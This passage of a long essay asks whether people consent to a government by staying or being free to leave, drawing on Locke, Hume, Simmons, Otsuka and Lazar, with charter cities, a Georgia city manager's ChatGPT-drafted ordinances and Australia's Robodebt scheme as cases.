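The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that a country may choose whom to admit, but must then offer citizenship to the people who live and work there. Otherwise, he thought, the citizens are tyrants over the rest. Martin Ruhs's *The Price of Rights* (2013) gives the best reason to hesitate before demanding this of the UAE. It compared labor migration programs in 46 countries and found that those that admitted workers more freely tended to restrict some of their rights. If the UAE had to give every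 foreigner a vote, it would probably admit far fewer, and a builder from Bihar might lose his chance of a much higher wage.

### Opening the borders

Somin would let far more people cross borders. He argues that people who live under the worst governments have the most to gain from foot voting, and that immigration law keeps most of them there. If he is right, a defender of exit who also supports strict immigration controls is defending an option that most of humanity can't use.

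Many people object that newcomers would overload public services or vote for bad policies, and so damage what attracted them. Ray and Pugliese estimate that 134 million adults would choose to move to the United States, more than a third of its present population. They wouldn't all come, and wages and rents would change as they arrived. Somin prefers what he calls "keyhole solutions", which address a specific problem without excluding anyone, such as restricting newcomers' welfare benefits or making them wait longer for the vote.

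These measures might well win over some voters who now oppose immigration. But the longer newcomers must wait for the right to vote, the more the country resembles the UAE. Open borders would not help Gebel's city, which depends on choosing its customers, or the daughter who cooks for her father.

### Those who most need to leave

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that a formal right to leave is least useful to the people who most need it. She was writing about religious and cultural groups within liberal countries, which some liberals would allow to treat women as inferior as long as any member may leave. Okin replied that girls in such groups often get less schooling than their brothers, marry early, and grow up believing that they should obey. By the time a woman is legally free to go, she may have children and no money of her own, and may never have seriously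 considered living any other way.

Okin also thought that exit could worsen these women's position within the group. Members can press for changes if the leaders fear losing them, and those members are mostly men. A woman who does leave may have to give up her family and her faith to be treated as an equal.

Her argument applies to countries and cities too. Suppose a woman's permit to live in the UAE depends on her husband, and he hits her. Since 2018, widows and divorced women have been able to stay for a year without a sponsor. This helps her after the divorce, but she has to get the divorce while he still controls her permit and perhaps the bank account. A ruler who competes for families is competing for whoever decides where the family lives. If the husband decides, the ruler has little reason to offer laws that protect his wife from him.

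Defenders of exit can answer that a woman who can't easily leave needs education, a refuge and some money to give her a better chance. Okin also wanted women to have realistic options. But some authority has to provide this help, often against the wishes of the people in charge. Because the woman who needs a refuge can't pay for it and her husband won't, a private city that depends on fees may not find such help profitable.

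### Changing government without moving house

The Swiss economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger propose letting people leave a government without moving home. In their system of "functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions", each public body would do one job, such as running schools or collecting waste, and could tax its members to pay for it. Two neighbors could belong to different school authorities, and either could switch if dissatisfied. For services tied to a place, the whole town would switch by a vote. Members would also vote on how each body is run, so they would have both exit and voice. Some Swiss cantons already have separate school communes that set their own taxes.

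The engineer could then switch to another business-licensing authority and keep her job, apartment and friends. Switching would take little more than filling in a form, so her current authority could hardly overcharge her, even if she had lived in the city for twenty years. She wouldn't need a visa, and her father's health and her languages wouldn't matter.

Some services can't work this way, because neighbors behind the same flood barrier get the same protection and need a common rule on noise at night. A resident who loses the town's vote on these matters can only accept the result or move. Most voters also hardly follow one government, and this arrangement would require them to follow many small ones.

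Choice can also separate people who are cheap to serve from those who aren't. Suppose a health authority has 100 members. Eighty cost it 500 a year each and twenty cost it 3,000, so it spends 100,000 and charges everyone 1,000. A rival then opens for healthy people only and charges 500. If the eighty switch, the twenty who remain have to pay 3,000 each for the care they had before.

Swiss and Dutch law largely prevents this in health insurance. Insurers must accept everyone who applies for the basic policy, and those with healthier customers pay into a fund for those with sicker ones. The same rules could apply to Frey and Eichenberger's jurisdictions. But some government would have to set the payments and force every authority to make them, and residents could leave that government only by moving.

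## Whether staying counts as consent

Many people could leave the place where they live but don't. Philosophers have argued since ancient Athens about whether such people agree to their government's rule by staying.

### Socrates and the Laws of Athens

In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates is in prison awaiting execution when his friend Crito offers to help him escape. Socrates answers by imagining what the Laws of Athens would say to him. Hume later wrote that this was the only ancient passage he had found that based obedience on a promise.

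The Laws first argue that Socrates owes them obedience as he would a parent, because they brought him into the world and educated him. Their second argument, unlike the first, relies on consent. Any Athenian who has grown up and seen how the city works may take his property and go wherever he wants if he dislikes it. Anyone who stays has entered into "an implied contract" to do as the city commands. Socrates had seventy years to think about it, and nobody forced or deceived him. He almost never traveled, he raised his children in Athens, and at his trial he could have proposed exile as his punishment.

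Some of this evidence shows only that Socrates liked Athens. His refusal of exile is better evidence of agreement, because he had a definite alternative at a definite time and turned it down.

The Laws also tell Socrates that a citizen who thinks a command is unjust may try to convince the city that it is wrong, an option the engineer's colleague in Abu Dhabi left out. Athenian citizens could speak and vote in the assembly. The engineer is free to leave, but she has far fewer ways to convince anyone.

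### Locke's traveler and Hume's sleeping passenger

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) holds that nobody comes under a government's authority without consenting to it. Few people expressly consent, so Locke argued that people also consent tacitly if they own land in a country, rent a room there for a week, or merely travel on its roads. He wrote that tacit consent extends, in effect, to "the very being of any one within the territories of that government".

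Tacit consent binds people only while they stay. Someone who has consented only tacitly may sell his land and join another country, but someone who has expressly promised allegiance is bound for life unless the government collapses or releases him. Gebel's contract combines express consent with the freedom to leave, since residents sign it but can cancel whenever they like.

Locke also held that foreigners can live under a government all their lives, and have a duty to obey it, without becoming members of the society. This describes most residents of the UAE quite well. But Locke would not have agreed with Srinivasan that consent can make any form of government legitimate, because he thought people have no absolute power over their own lives and so can't give a ruler such power.

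Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), replied that living somewhere can express consent only if a person thinks she has a choice. Most people believe that they owe allegiance because of where they were born. Many also have no free choice to leave, such as a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. It would be absurd to say that the man accepts the captain's authority by staying aboard, when he would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

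Hume imagines a usurper who drives out the lawful prince and rules for ten years with troops so disciplined that nobody dares to complain. The prince then returns with an army, and the people are overjoyed. They lived quietly under both men, so if staying counts as consent, they consented to the usurper as much as to the prince.

He also doubted that consent explains very much. If a philosopher says that people must obey the government because they promised to, Hume asks why they must keep promises. His answer is that society couldn't function otherwise, which is already a reason to obey the government. A defender of consent can reply that this shows why people need some government, but not why the engineer should obey Abu Dhabi's in particular, which a promise would explain.

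### Five conditions for silence

Silence sometimes clearly expresses consent, as when a committee member says nothing after the chair asks for objections. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, gives five conditions for silence to count as consent.

1. The person knows that the situation calls for her to consent or refuse.
2. She has a reasonable period in which to object, and she knows how to do it.
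3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The way of objecting is reasonable and fairly easy.
5. Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for her.

Members' silence would mean very little if the chair accepted objections only from those who could do a perfect back handspring, or if he had objectors dismissed and imprisoned.

Ordinary residence fails the conditions about knowledge and timing. Nobody tells residents that staying will count as agreement, invites them to object, or sets a deadline. A government could easily correct this by sending each resident a letter on their eighteenth birthday, explaining that anyone still there in two years will have accepted its authority. The philosopher Joseph Tussman thought such a choice would be enough. In his view, a decision to stay can be voluntary even if the alternative, emigration, is unpleasant.

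Simmons thinks the letter would still leave the last two conditions in doubt. The government could pay for poor people's tickets, but many people value their home, family and friends above everything else, and they can't take these with them. For most of them emigration may well be a disaster, "if only a small one". He concludes that perhaps no procedure could turn staying into consent.

Simmons points out that consent is an act, though people often confuse it with approval. A smuggler who promises to obey the law is therefore bound by his promise even if he hates the government. Admiring the government doesn't bind a resident who has never agreed to anything. Likewise, being satisfied with TAMM doesn't mean its users have authorized anyone to rule them.

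Simmons suspects that Locke was really thinking of what philosophers call the principle of fair play, rather than consent. People who use the roads and rely on the police benefit from their neighbors' obedience to the law, so perhaps they should obey it too. This principle could bind people who never agreed to anything, because their duty would come from accepting the benefits. Freedom to leave would matter mainly as evidence that they had accepted them.

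### People who stay because they want to

Most political philosophers now think that a government can't base its authority on the fact that its residents stay. *Consent by Residence* (Puryear 2019) gives perhaps the best recent argument that it can.

His first example is a sign at a port terminal in Barbados saying that anyone who entered was consenting to a search. Puryear read the sign and walked in because he wanted to see the town. He had no particular intention to consent, but he clearly couldn't have complained if the guards had searched him, so people can consent without intending to.

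He then argues that people needn't know they are consenting, as long as they should know. Educated adults understand that they submit to another country's laws when they travel there. He thinks they need only a small step to see that they do the same by staying at home.

Puryear answers Hume with an example from Locke. A man wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has longed to see. He can't leave, but he stays willingly because he is glad to be there. Puryear thinks most Americans are like this man, and guesses that fewer than one in ten stay in the country only because they have no alternative. He accepts that those few don't consent by staying.

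The Barbados example is convincing, but the argument about travelers is weaker. A tourist knows that the local police can arrest her, and that she can't get off by saying she is only visiting. It doesn't follow that she thinks she has given them the right to arrest her. A merchant captured by pirates also knows whose orders apply on the ship, but he doesn't think he has given the pirates the right to command him.

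The man in the locked room stays voluntarily, but he communicates nothing by staying. Similarly, a woman who lives in Chennai to be near her mother would stay under almost any government, so her staying, though voluntary, is no evidence that she accepts the present one.

Puryear also describes a party where the host announces that guests who stay past ten o'clock agree to help pay for the cleaning. Someone who hears this and loses track of time still has to pay. The philosopher Michael Huemer, from whom Puryear adapts the example, thinks such announcements bind guests because the house belongs to the host. If a stranger walked into your house and announced that you would owe him money for staying past ten, you would owe him nothing. A government that tells residents to accept its rules or leave assumes that it already has the right to set the terms.

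Private cities have a stronger case than most states for treating staying as consent, because the company that runs the city has usually bought its land from willing sellers. It can therefore set terms for newcomers, much as a host can for guests, but not for people on neighbouring land.

Puryear limits his conclusion to liberal democracies, partly because a dictatorship may manipulate people into wanting to stay. Even in liberal democracies, a government's claim to consent would be weakest where the most people want to leave. In Honduras, so many adults would like to leave that a large minority might not count as consenting.

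Other philosophers have looked for a way to refuse consent without moving. *Tacit consent and political legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* (Davis 2017) treats it as a reasonable presumption of consent that evidence can overturn. A resident could then refuse by protesting. But this works only where protest is safe. If the authorities can deport a foreigner for complaining, her silence is hardly evidence that she consents.

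### Communities that anyone may leave

Robert Nozick jokes in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on. He is more interested in communities that people join deliberately. He asks readers to imagine creating any world and filling it with anyone they like, but with everyone free to leave for a world of their own. If you make yourself king and keep the whole harvest, all your subjects will leave. A world lasts only if nobody in it would prefer another one that would also last, so you have to offer each person about as much as others would offer her to join them.

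Nozick wanted a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. Within it, communities could have almost any rules, including some that he thought a state must not impose, such as compulsory sharing of income. He acknowledged that moving is difficult and that children are a hard case, because they need to hear about other communities and their own community may not want them to.

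Nozick's framework makes a good case that a community may impose strict rules on people who chose it, but it doesn't show that anyone consented to the minimal state that contains these communities. Nozick instead defended that state by arguing that it could develop without violating anyone's rights.

Chandran Kukathas asks for less in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He describes a good society as one made up of many associations, each with its own authority, where nobody may be forced to stay in any of them. An association's authority rests on its members' acquiescence, even if its rules are unjust. Kukathas also argues that people can be free to leave even if they would lose a great deal by leaving. He has a point. If Abu Dhabi doubled the engineer's salary, she would lose much more by leaving, but she would be no less free to leave.

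A migrant worker who leaves gives up a salary she has only because she came, whereas a woman who must leave the village where she was born gives up something no ruler gave her. Kukathas's view does not easily account for this difference or for Okin's point that the people who most need to leave are often the least able to. Acquiescence is a weak basis for authority in any case, because people acquiesce in many things they think nobody has a right to do to them.

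Somin's comparison of votes with moves may be a better argument that exit expresses real choice. Suppose a woman would value a better government at $6,000 a year, and moving to a place that has one would cost her the equivalent of $4,000 a year. If she moves, she gains $2,000 a year. If she stays and votes, her vote is worth a hundredth of a cent, at Somin's odds of one in sixty million of deciding the election. Moving also gets her the government she picked, whereas if she votes and loses, she has to live under one she voted against.

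The calculation changes if she cares about other people. Suppose the better candidate is worth $200 to each of 300 million people, or $60 billion in total. A vote with a one in 60 million chance of electing that candidate then has an expected value of $1,000. So voting may do more for everyone else than moving does, even though moving usually does more for the person who moves.

A mover also chooses among governments as they are. The engineer decided for herself which city to live in, but she had no influence on whether people there need a license to work from home. Her move is better evidence that she accepted the city's government as a whole than a vote for the losing side would be, but it is poor evidence that she accepted the license rule.

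### A fair share to leave with

The philosopher Michael Otsuka accepts Hume's objection about the peasant, but thinks a fairer distribution of resources would answer it. Locke allowed people to claim unowned land if they left "enough and as good" for others. Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, takes this condition to mean that everyone is entitled to a share of the world's resources that gives them the same opportunity for well-being, so someone with a disability may need a larger share.

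Under Otsuka's proposal, a person who rejected every government could take her share of resources as a plot of land and govern herself there. She would have an alternative that Hume's passenger, who could leave the ship only by jumping into the sea, lacked. Otsuka admits that most people would be miserable living alone, however much they owned. For them, staying expresses consent only if they can choose from a wide variety of societies and have enough money to move to one and do well there. He therefore favors a confederation of small, self-governing cities, towns and regions. This looks rather like what charter city advocates want, except that everyone would have a fair share of resources before choosing.

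Otsuka adds, in a comment on a blog post about his book (*Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, Bertram 2004), that people must be fully compensated for the costs of leaving, including lost social ties. If moving would cost a homeowner the equivalent of 4,000 a year, and she would receive 4,000 a year after leaving, her government couldn't overcharge her at all without giving her a reason to go. So the compensation that makes her consent valid would also make her threat to leave much stronger. But somebody would have to decide what her friendships are worth, and she would have a reason to exaggerate.

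Otsuka thinks that consent in such fair conditions can legitimize even a very harsh society, such as one set up by a group who copy the court at Versailles and draw lots to decide who will be a duke and who a peasant. Bertram objects that people can escape other bad bargains through bankruptcy and divorce. On Otsuka's view, someone who joins a theocracy when young and later loses her faith would have no complaint if it punished her for losing it. Otsuka replies that a permanent commitment requires a much higher standard of informed consent, which eighteen-year-olds in love probably wouldn't meet. Bertram's objection still seems right, because rich and well-informed adults make terrible decisions too. The disagreement matters less for a contract like Gebel's, which residents can cancel.

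Otsuka's conditions don't hold anywhere. In a comment on Bertram's *Libertarianism without inequality (5)* (2003), he says that actual states systematically violate people's right not to be ruled without their consent. He doesn't conclude that everyone should stop obeying the law, because he thinks the resulting anarchy would be worse.

Otsuka's view differs from Simmons's on the builder from Bihar who signs a contract to work in Abu Dhabi. Nobody threatens the builder, and refusing would leave him no worse off, so he seems to meet Simmons's conditions. By Otsuka's standard, he hasn't validly consented to the emirate's authority, because he never had a fair share of resources. Simmons doesn't think injustice alone cancels consent, since even a promise to a scoundrel can be binding. It would also be bad for poor people if nobody could rely on their promises. A reasonable compromise is that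 the builder's signature commits him to finishing the job, but that the emirate gains a right to make new rules for him for the next twenty years only if he agrees to that when he has better alternatives.

### The newcomer, the child and the earlier resident

These tests give different results for an adult who signs a contract on arrival, a child born in the new jurisdiction, and a resident who lived there before the new government.

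| | Adult who signs on arrival | Child born there | Earlier resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know that the government is asking for her consent? | Yes, if the contract is clear | Only if someone asks when she grows up | Only if someone asks |
| Can she easily refuse? | Yes, by not signing | Usually only by emigrating | Usually only by moving away |
| What does she lose by refusing? | The offer | The only home she has known | A home she had before the government existed |
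| Did she have a fair share of resources? | Depends on her savings and other offers | Depends largely on her parents | Depends on what she owns and where she could go |

The consent argument is strongest for an adult who chooses to move in. Hume himself wrote that the "truest tacit consent" is that of a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its government and laws. A signature, which Próspera requires, is even stronger evidence of consent. By this test, a new city whose residents sign a contract does better than most democracies. Simmons concludes that only a tiny minority has consented in most modern states. He doesn't count voting as consent, because the average voter doesn't intend to consent to anything.

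A resident's consent may not last as long as she stays. A promise doesn't expire because it has become harder to break, so after twenty years she is still bound by the terms she signed. But if the operator wants to change those terms, it needs her agreement again, and refusing would now mean losing her home and friends. This is a good reason for Gebel's rule that neither side can change the contract alone.

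The daughter of a resident who signed a private city's contract has not signed it herself. Locke held that a father can't bind his children, and that a child is "born a subject of no country or government" until she is old enough to choose. But he allowed a father to attach conditions to the land he leaves, so the daughter might inherit an apartment in the city only if she accepts its contract. If she refused, she would lose the place where she grew up.

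A city that wanted the consent of a resident's daughter could ask her at eighteen, give her several years to decide, pay her moving expenses, and arrange for another city to admit her. Otsuka thinks parents also have a duty to raise their children to be able to choose and to leave. Even then, refusing would mean giving up much more than it did for her mother. The situation is almost reversed for foreigners' children in the UAE, who don't become citizens by birth. A foreign resident can usually sponsor a son only until he is 25. The son has to show that he qualifies to stay, and nobody asks whether he accepts the government.

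The argument that staying counts as consent is weakest for people who lived in the area before the zone existed. Suppose a new zone takes in a village like Crawfish Rock. An engineer in Chennai who dislikes the zone's terms can stay where he is, but a villager who dislikes them has to leave her home. She is like a homeowner whose uninvited visitor announces that she will owe him money if she is still in her house after ten. Plato's Crito bases Socrates' duty to obey the laws of Athens partly on his upbringing under them, but the zone's operator played no such part in the villager's upbringing.

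If she voted no in a referendum, the result wouldn't count as her consent either. Locke thought that a majority can bind a minority only among people who have already agreed to form one community. The vote might justify the zone on other grounds, such as fairness, but the justification would then come from voice. To get her consent, the operator would have to let her refuse and stay under the old law. That is possible for income tax or business licenses but hardly possible for sewage.

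The consent argument for contract cities also weakens over time, as more of their adults are people who grew up there. Suppose a city opens with 10,000 adults who all signed its contract. Forty years later it has 20,000 adults, of whom 12,000 grew up there and never had a real choice. The consent argument now covers the other 8,000, or 40 percent. Residents may nevertheless have become more confident that the government is legitimate. Hume observed that people come to accept even a conqueror's family as lawful rulers if it stays in power long enough.

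The city could claim authority over only the 8,000 who signed. Simmons mentions this possibility, "partial legitimacy", and says that as far as he knows no classic consent theorist tried it. Partial legitimacy would work for arbitration between signatories, but the city could hardly run a criminal court that had authority over a thief only if he had signed.

### Protection without consent

*Exit Left* (Robert S. Taylor, 2017) defends exit without relying on anyone's consent. Taylor is a republican in the philosophical sense, which is unrelated to the American party. For republicans such as Philip Pettit, a person is unfree if somebody can interfere in her choices at will and with impunity, even if he is kind. They call this domination, and most want to prevent it with elections, courts and a free press.

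Taylor starts from an example of Pettit's. A man who drinks too much gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over that evening, he doesn't dominate the man, because he is following the man's instructions. Taylor adds that if the man could choose from many people offering this service, and could easily switch, he would hardly need to give instructions, because keepers who served him badly would lose his business. A credible threat to leave can also make keepers listen to his complaints.

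The argument that staying counts as consent, like the argument that exit disciplines governments, works only if people are legally and financially able to leave and their departure hurts whoever has power over them. Taylor therefore wants governments to provide relocation vouchers, better information and a basic income. He thinks exit can discipline cities and provinces that lose tax revenue when people leave. National governments face much less pressure, except on a few matters such as corporate tax, because leaving a country is hard for everyone but large companies and a global elite.

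Taylor's argument has a clear advantage over the consent argument because a voucher can protect the child and the earlier resident even though neither has agreed to anything. It also gives rulers less excuse for making exit difficult. Under the consent argument, a ruler may be tempted to say that anyone who came voluntarily has accepted the conditions for leaving, however hard they make it to leave.

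But republicans care about what a ruler can do as well as what he does. A ruler may treat the engineer well because she could leave, and still be able to cancel her permit or forbid her to travel. He then controls her ability to leave, which is supposed to protect her from him. Within a federation, a national government can guarantee that people may move between provinces, and voters can restrain that government. An independent emirate, or a private city with no authority above it, has nobody to give such a guarantee.

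Even where residents can reliably leave, governing better than others doesn't by itself give a government the right to rule. Abu Dhabi wouldn't gain authority over Chennai by issuing permits faster.

Someone who agrees with Hobbes or Hume that good government is enough for authority can use Taylor's conditions to judge which governments are good enough. But if authority requires consent or a share in political control, meeting those conditions shows only that residents are less at the ruler's mercy. That may justify the ruler in imposing some of the fines and permits, which is a right to rule in the weakest sense, but it doesn't give residents a duty to obey.

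Rulers can act on Taylor's argument whichever view is correct. Abu Dhabi could, for example, let the engineer keep her residence permit for a year after she loses her job. She would then be freer to complain and to look for work elsewhere.

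## Why consent to an automated administration is harder

People who argue about consent usually assume a ruler who gives orders that people can understand and, at some risk, disobey. Software can govern without giving orders. If every bank in a city requires a license number to open a business account, the engineer from Chennai can't run her consultancy without one, whatever she thinks about her duty to obey. Residents may also not know that such a system exists, how it reaches its results, or when it changes.

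### Lazar's objections to exit

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that freedom to leave can't justify this kind of power. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar, 2024) is mainly about social networks, search engines, online marketplaces and AI assistants. Lazar thinks the companies behind them govern their users, because they decide and enforce how users may deal with one another. He therefore asks who gave these companies the right to govern, as well as whether they govern well. Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts, often reaches sensible conclusions through careful procedures, but Lazar thinks it has no authority because Facebook created it by itself. He thinks authority has to come from the community being governed, through democratic procedures.

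An obvious reply is that people who dislike one platform can use another. Lazar raises three objections.

One person's agreement can't authorize something that affects everybody. Suppose a company can guess your habits from other people's data once enough of them agree to share it. Refusing to share yours won't prevent that, so you may as well agree and take the small benefit on offer. Your agreement then shows only that you prefer the benefit to nothing.

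Staying on a platform gives its owner authority only if users have a reasonable alternative, so a choice between two awful platforms gives neither owner authority. Even if a good alternative exists, the owner of a badly run platform can exploit it by claiming authority on the grounds that users could have gone there, without taking on the burdens of governing responsibly.

A ruler who tells people to accept the rules or leave isn't treating them as equals, and they aren't governing themselves, even if they could all leave easily.

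### From platforms to cities

Lazar's point about shared effects applies at least as strongly to territory as to platforms, because neighbors breathe the same air and live under the same noise rules. Unlike a platform, a contract city can partly answer this objection if everyone its rules affect has signed, as Gebel intends. Each resident has then accepted the consequences of the others' choices. The objection still holds for people nearby who signed nothing, like the villagers of Crawfish Rock, and for residents who signed only because refusing would have changed nothing.

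A reasonable alternative also matters more for cities, because moving house is so much harder than deleting an app. The complaint that a worse city takes advantage of better rivals is less convincing. Suppose one city spends 300 a year per resident on an independent appeals tribunal, and its neighbor has no tribunal and charges 300 less. On the consent argument, the cheaper city has authority partly because its residents could have moved to the better one. People normally judge agreements by the alternatives, even if the result here may look unfair. A worker who takes a hard job after turning down an easier one has agreed to it more clearly than somebody with no other offer, and nobody says that the employer offering the hard job is exploiting the one offering the easier job.

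The result is still somewhat odd, because if the better city closed its tribunal, the neighboring city could lose its right to rule without having changed anything.

Lazar also thinks an alternative is reasonable only if its rulers have proper authority. Their authority would then have to come from something other than exit, or the argument would be circular. A defender of exit can reply that the alternative only has to be decent, since people can freely choose between two good employers whom nobody elected.

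For Lazar, "take it or leave it" is insulting from a platform but not from a shop, because a platform also settles its users' disputes with one another. Governments do this constantly, much more than platforms do, so the objection clearly applies to territorial governments too. But it depends on the belief that people have a claim to govern themselves together. The classical liberals whom Ellerman describes think adults may sign that claim away, and someone who agrees with them will see nothing wrong with the offer as long as people can refuse it.

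Lazar also doubts that a state can transfer its authority to a private ruler. He writes that democratic states shouldn't authorize private entities to engage in "quasi-feudal governance". On this view, Próspera would lack authority over its residents even if the Honduran Congress had created the zone lawfully.

### Being able to resist

Lazar proposes instead that, where the stakes are fairly high, a government has proper authority only if people can resist its rule, through protest and disobedience as well as elections. If they could resist without much personal sacrifice and choose not to, that implies some endorsement.

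Their silence is still ambiguous. A resident may keep quiet because she is busy or because she doesn't expect anyone to join her. Lazar allows for this by saying only that such silence helps to confer authority. But silence is better evidence of consent than staying is, because a resident can object to one rule without giving up her home.

Ordinary law leaves room for resistance partly by accident. Police can't watch everybody, so a law works only if most people know what it says and follow it voluntarily. Rulers therefore have to publish their laws, which lets people criticize the laws. Anyone willing to take the risk can also break a law openly and invite others to join in. Lazar calls these features of law "accidental virtues".

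Software can remove options that human officials can often only forbid. Lazar imagines Pre-Emptopolis, a virtual world whose designers have removed every option they disapprove of. Nobody there can steal or send a forbidden message, so the designers don't need to announce rules or punish anyone. Residents have no duty to obey the law, since they have no way of disobeying it. But it still makes sense to ask what gives the designers the right to decide what residents can do.

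The engineer's consultancy shows how residents lose the chance to challenge a rule by breaking it. Under an ordinary licensing law, she could take clients without a license. If an inspector fined her, she could contest the fine, and a judge would have to read the rule. A newspaper might report that the city was prosecuting people for working at their kitchen tables. If the licensing system is connected to the banks, the bank's software rejects her application, so she commits no offense and no court hears the case, and she may never learn that five hundred other people got the same message.

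However, some rules are better if nobody can break them. A payroll system that won't let an employer pay less than the agreed wage would protect the builder from Bihar better than a law he had to enforce himself. A reasonable condition is therefore that people can safely challenge any rule, including those that software enforces, even if they can't disobey it. The licensing system could, for example, give the engineer a temporary license "under protest" and send the dispute to a court, which would have ninety days to decide.

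Lazar acknowledges that no existing system has the control he imagines. A city also has one advantage over a platform, because people can meet in its streets, and turning up at a protest shows more commitment than clicking on a petition. Software can't take that meeting place away, but a government that can deport people for protesting there can make it much less useful.

### What residents of Kingsland didn't know

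In Simmons's account, consent binds people only if they know the important facts. A newcomer to an automated city may not even know which decisions AI makes.

For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh asked more than 120 local governments for transcripts of chatbot sessions that officials had used in writing laws. Some refused, and a few sent screenshots. Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia (a US city of about 20,000 people), sent all 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account, covering November 2023 to September 2026.

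In December 2025, Spell gave ChatGPT another Georgia county's proposed rules for data centers and told it to rewrite them for Kingsland. It produced a draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March. Before the vote, one member called it "really good work" and said they didn't know who had put it together.

Kingsland's ordinance allowed large data centers in light and heavy industrial districts, but the city has no heavy industrial district, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). The ordinance also let the city manager waive a cooling requirement. Georgia law requires a public hearing before zoning decisions, and the city hadn't held one, though Spell maintains one may not have been necessary.

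ChatGPT had also drafted an ordinance on water backflow. It offered to turn a short draft into a full ordinance, then to add a fee schedule, then to write a staff guide. Spell answered "yes" each time, and two weeks later the city adopted the result almost unchanged, Raw Story reports. The ordinance included a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent said should have been a one-time charge.

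This is the most extensive kind of AI-run administration, in which AI helps set the rules, and it arose unannounced in a small elected government. Spell says that he and his staff review every ordinance and that AI isn't running the city. But *Vers des municipalités pilotées à l'IA ?* (Guillaud, 2026) reports that when Hsieh asked what some terms in another resolution referred to, Spell replied that one would have to ask GPT. If the official who submitted a rule can't explain it, residents can hardly have given informed consent to it.

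Spell might have made similar errors without ChatGPT, since small towns have always copied one another's ordinances, mistakes included, and he was doing work that a larger city would give to a lawyer. He was also unusually open about using it. Online Journalism Awards' *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* describes how a journalist needed public records requests to learn that local officials in Washington State had quietly used ChatGPT for policy documents and replies to constituents.

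Complaints led Kingsland to reconsider. The head of a local river conservation group met Spell in April, and he learned there about the missing hearing. In May the city announced that it might suspend the ordinance for 90 days and take public comment. Its notice included the manager's apology for an "unintentional procedural oversight" (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The council later rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026). None of this required anyone to leave Kingsland, and residents would have had to know what was wrong before they could leave because of it.

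### Agreeing to a system that changes

Hsieh's transcripts also show a change that nobody in Kingsland chose. Guillaud reports that in April 2025 ChatGPT began to end more than half of its replies to Spell by suggesting a concrete next step. Spell accepted these suggestions when he wrote the backflow ordinance, so a California company's product update affected how a city in Georgia made its laws.

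A contract can forbid a government from changing its written rules without the residents' agreement, as Gebel's does, but a new AI model can change results while the rules stay the same. Suppose a city's licensing system approves 900 of 1,000 applications. After an update that leaves the contract unchanged, it still approves 900, so the published approval rate is the same, but it now refuses 40 people whom the old version would have approved and approves 40 whom the old version would have refused.

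The city could detect this by keeping a fixed set of past applications and running each new version on them before using it. If more than, say, 1 percent of the results changed, the city could treat the update as a change of rules, notify residents and give them a chance to object. Residents' original agreement would then mean more, because they could see when the city was departing from it.

Reading the system's instructions might not be enough. Lazar points out that companies train language models on broad and sometimes conflicting principles and leave the model to weigh them. Even if the city publishes every word it gave the model, a newcomer can't check how the model will weigh "public benefit" against "neighborhood character" the way she can check whether a rule says "five shipments".

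### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government ran an automated scheme, Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme worked mainly by averaging recipients' incomes.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job, and claimed benefits in the second half. Australia pays benefits by the fortnight, and she truthfully reported no income for each fortnight of her claim.

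1. The system took her yearly income of A$26,000 from the tax office.
2. It divided that by 26, as if she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.
3. It compared this with her reports and found 13 fortnights in which she seemed to have hidden A$1,000.
4. The government sent her a notice of a debt, and she had to prove that she didn't owe it.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the Australian government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, or about A$2,000 each. The official inquiry called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

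IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system". It used a short formula. This makes it a useful test, because its victims faced a much simpler system than the ones governments are buying now.

The option to leave Australia would have done little to help them. The discipline argument fails here because a government usually saves money, at least in the short run, when someone who receives benefits leaves. The threat of her departure therefore gives it no reason to treat her better.

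Leaving also wouldn't have canceled the debts. Some went back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), and a 2016 law had removed the six-year limit on going to court to recover them. The government could also stop debtors from leaving the country. According to the Department of Social Services' *Departure prohibition orders*, officials may order this if a person hasn't made satisfactory arrangements to pay a social security debt and they think the order desirable. While the scheme was running, the responsible minister said that this measure would not target people who were still receiving welfare or making repayments, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer, so it was aimed at people who had already left the welfare system.

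A private city without a welfare system couldn't repeat Robodebt exactly, but its operator could decide that a thousand residents had underpaid for electricity three years ago and bill them all. Residents who moved away would still owe the money under the contract they had signed, unless an arbitrator ruled otherwise.

Voice worked, but slowly. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and a tribunal ruled against income averaging in many individual cases. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the government carried on anyway until 2019. That November, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone, and a court ruled against the scheme. A class action was settled in 2020, and the party that won the 2022 election had promised the inquiry.

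Elections and courts failed to protect hundreds of thousands of people from Robodebt for about three years after criticism of it started. Many of the victims were poor, and most voters never received a notice. A defender of exit can fairly use the case to show that a vote is weak protection for an unpopular minority, but it doesn't show that exit would have protected them better.

### When software is easier to challenge

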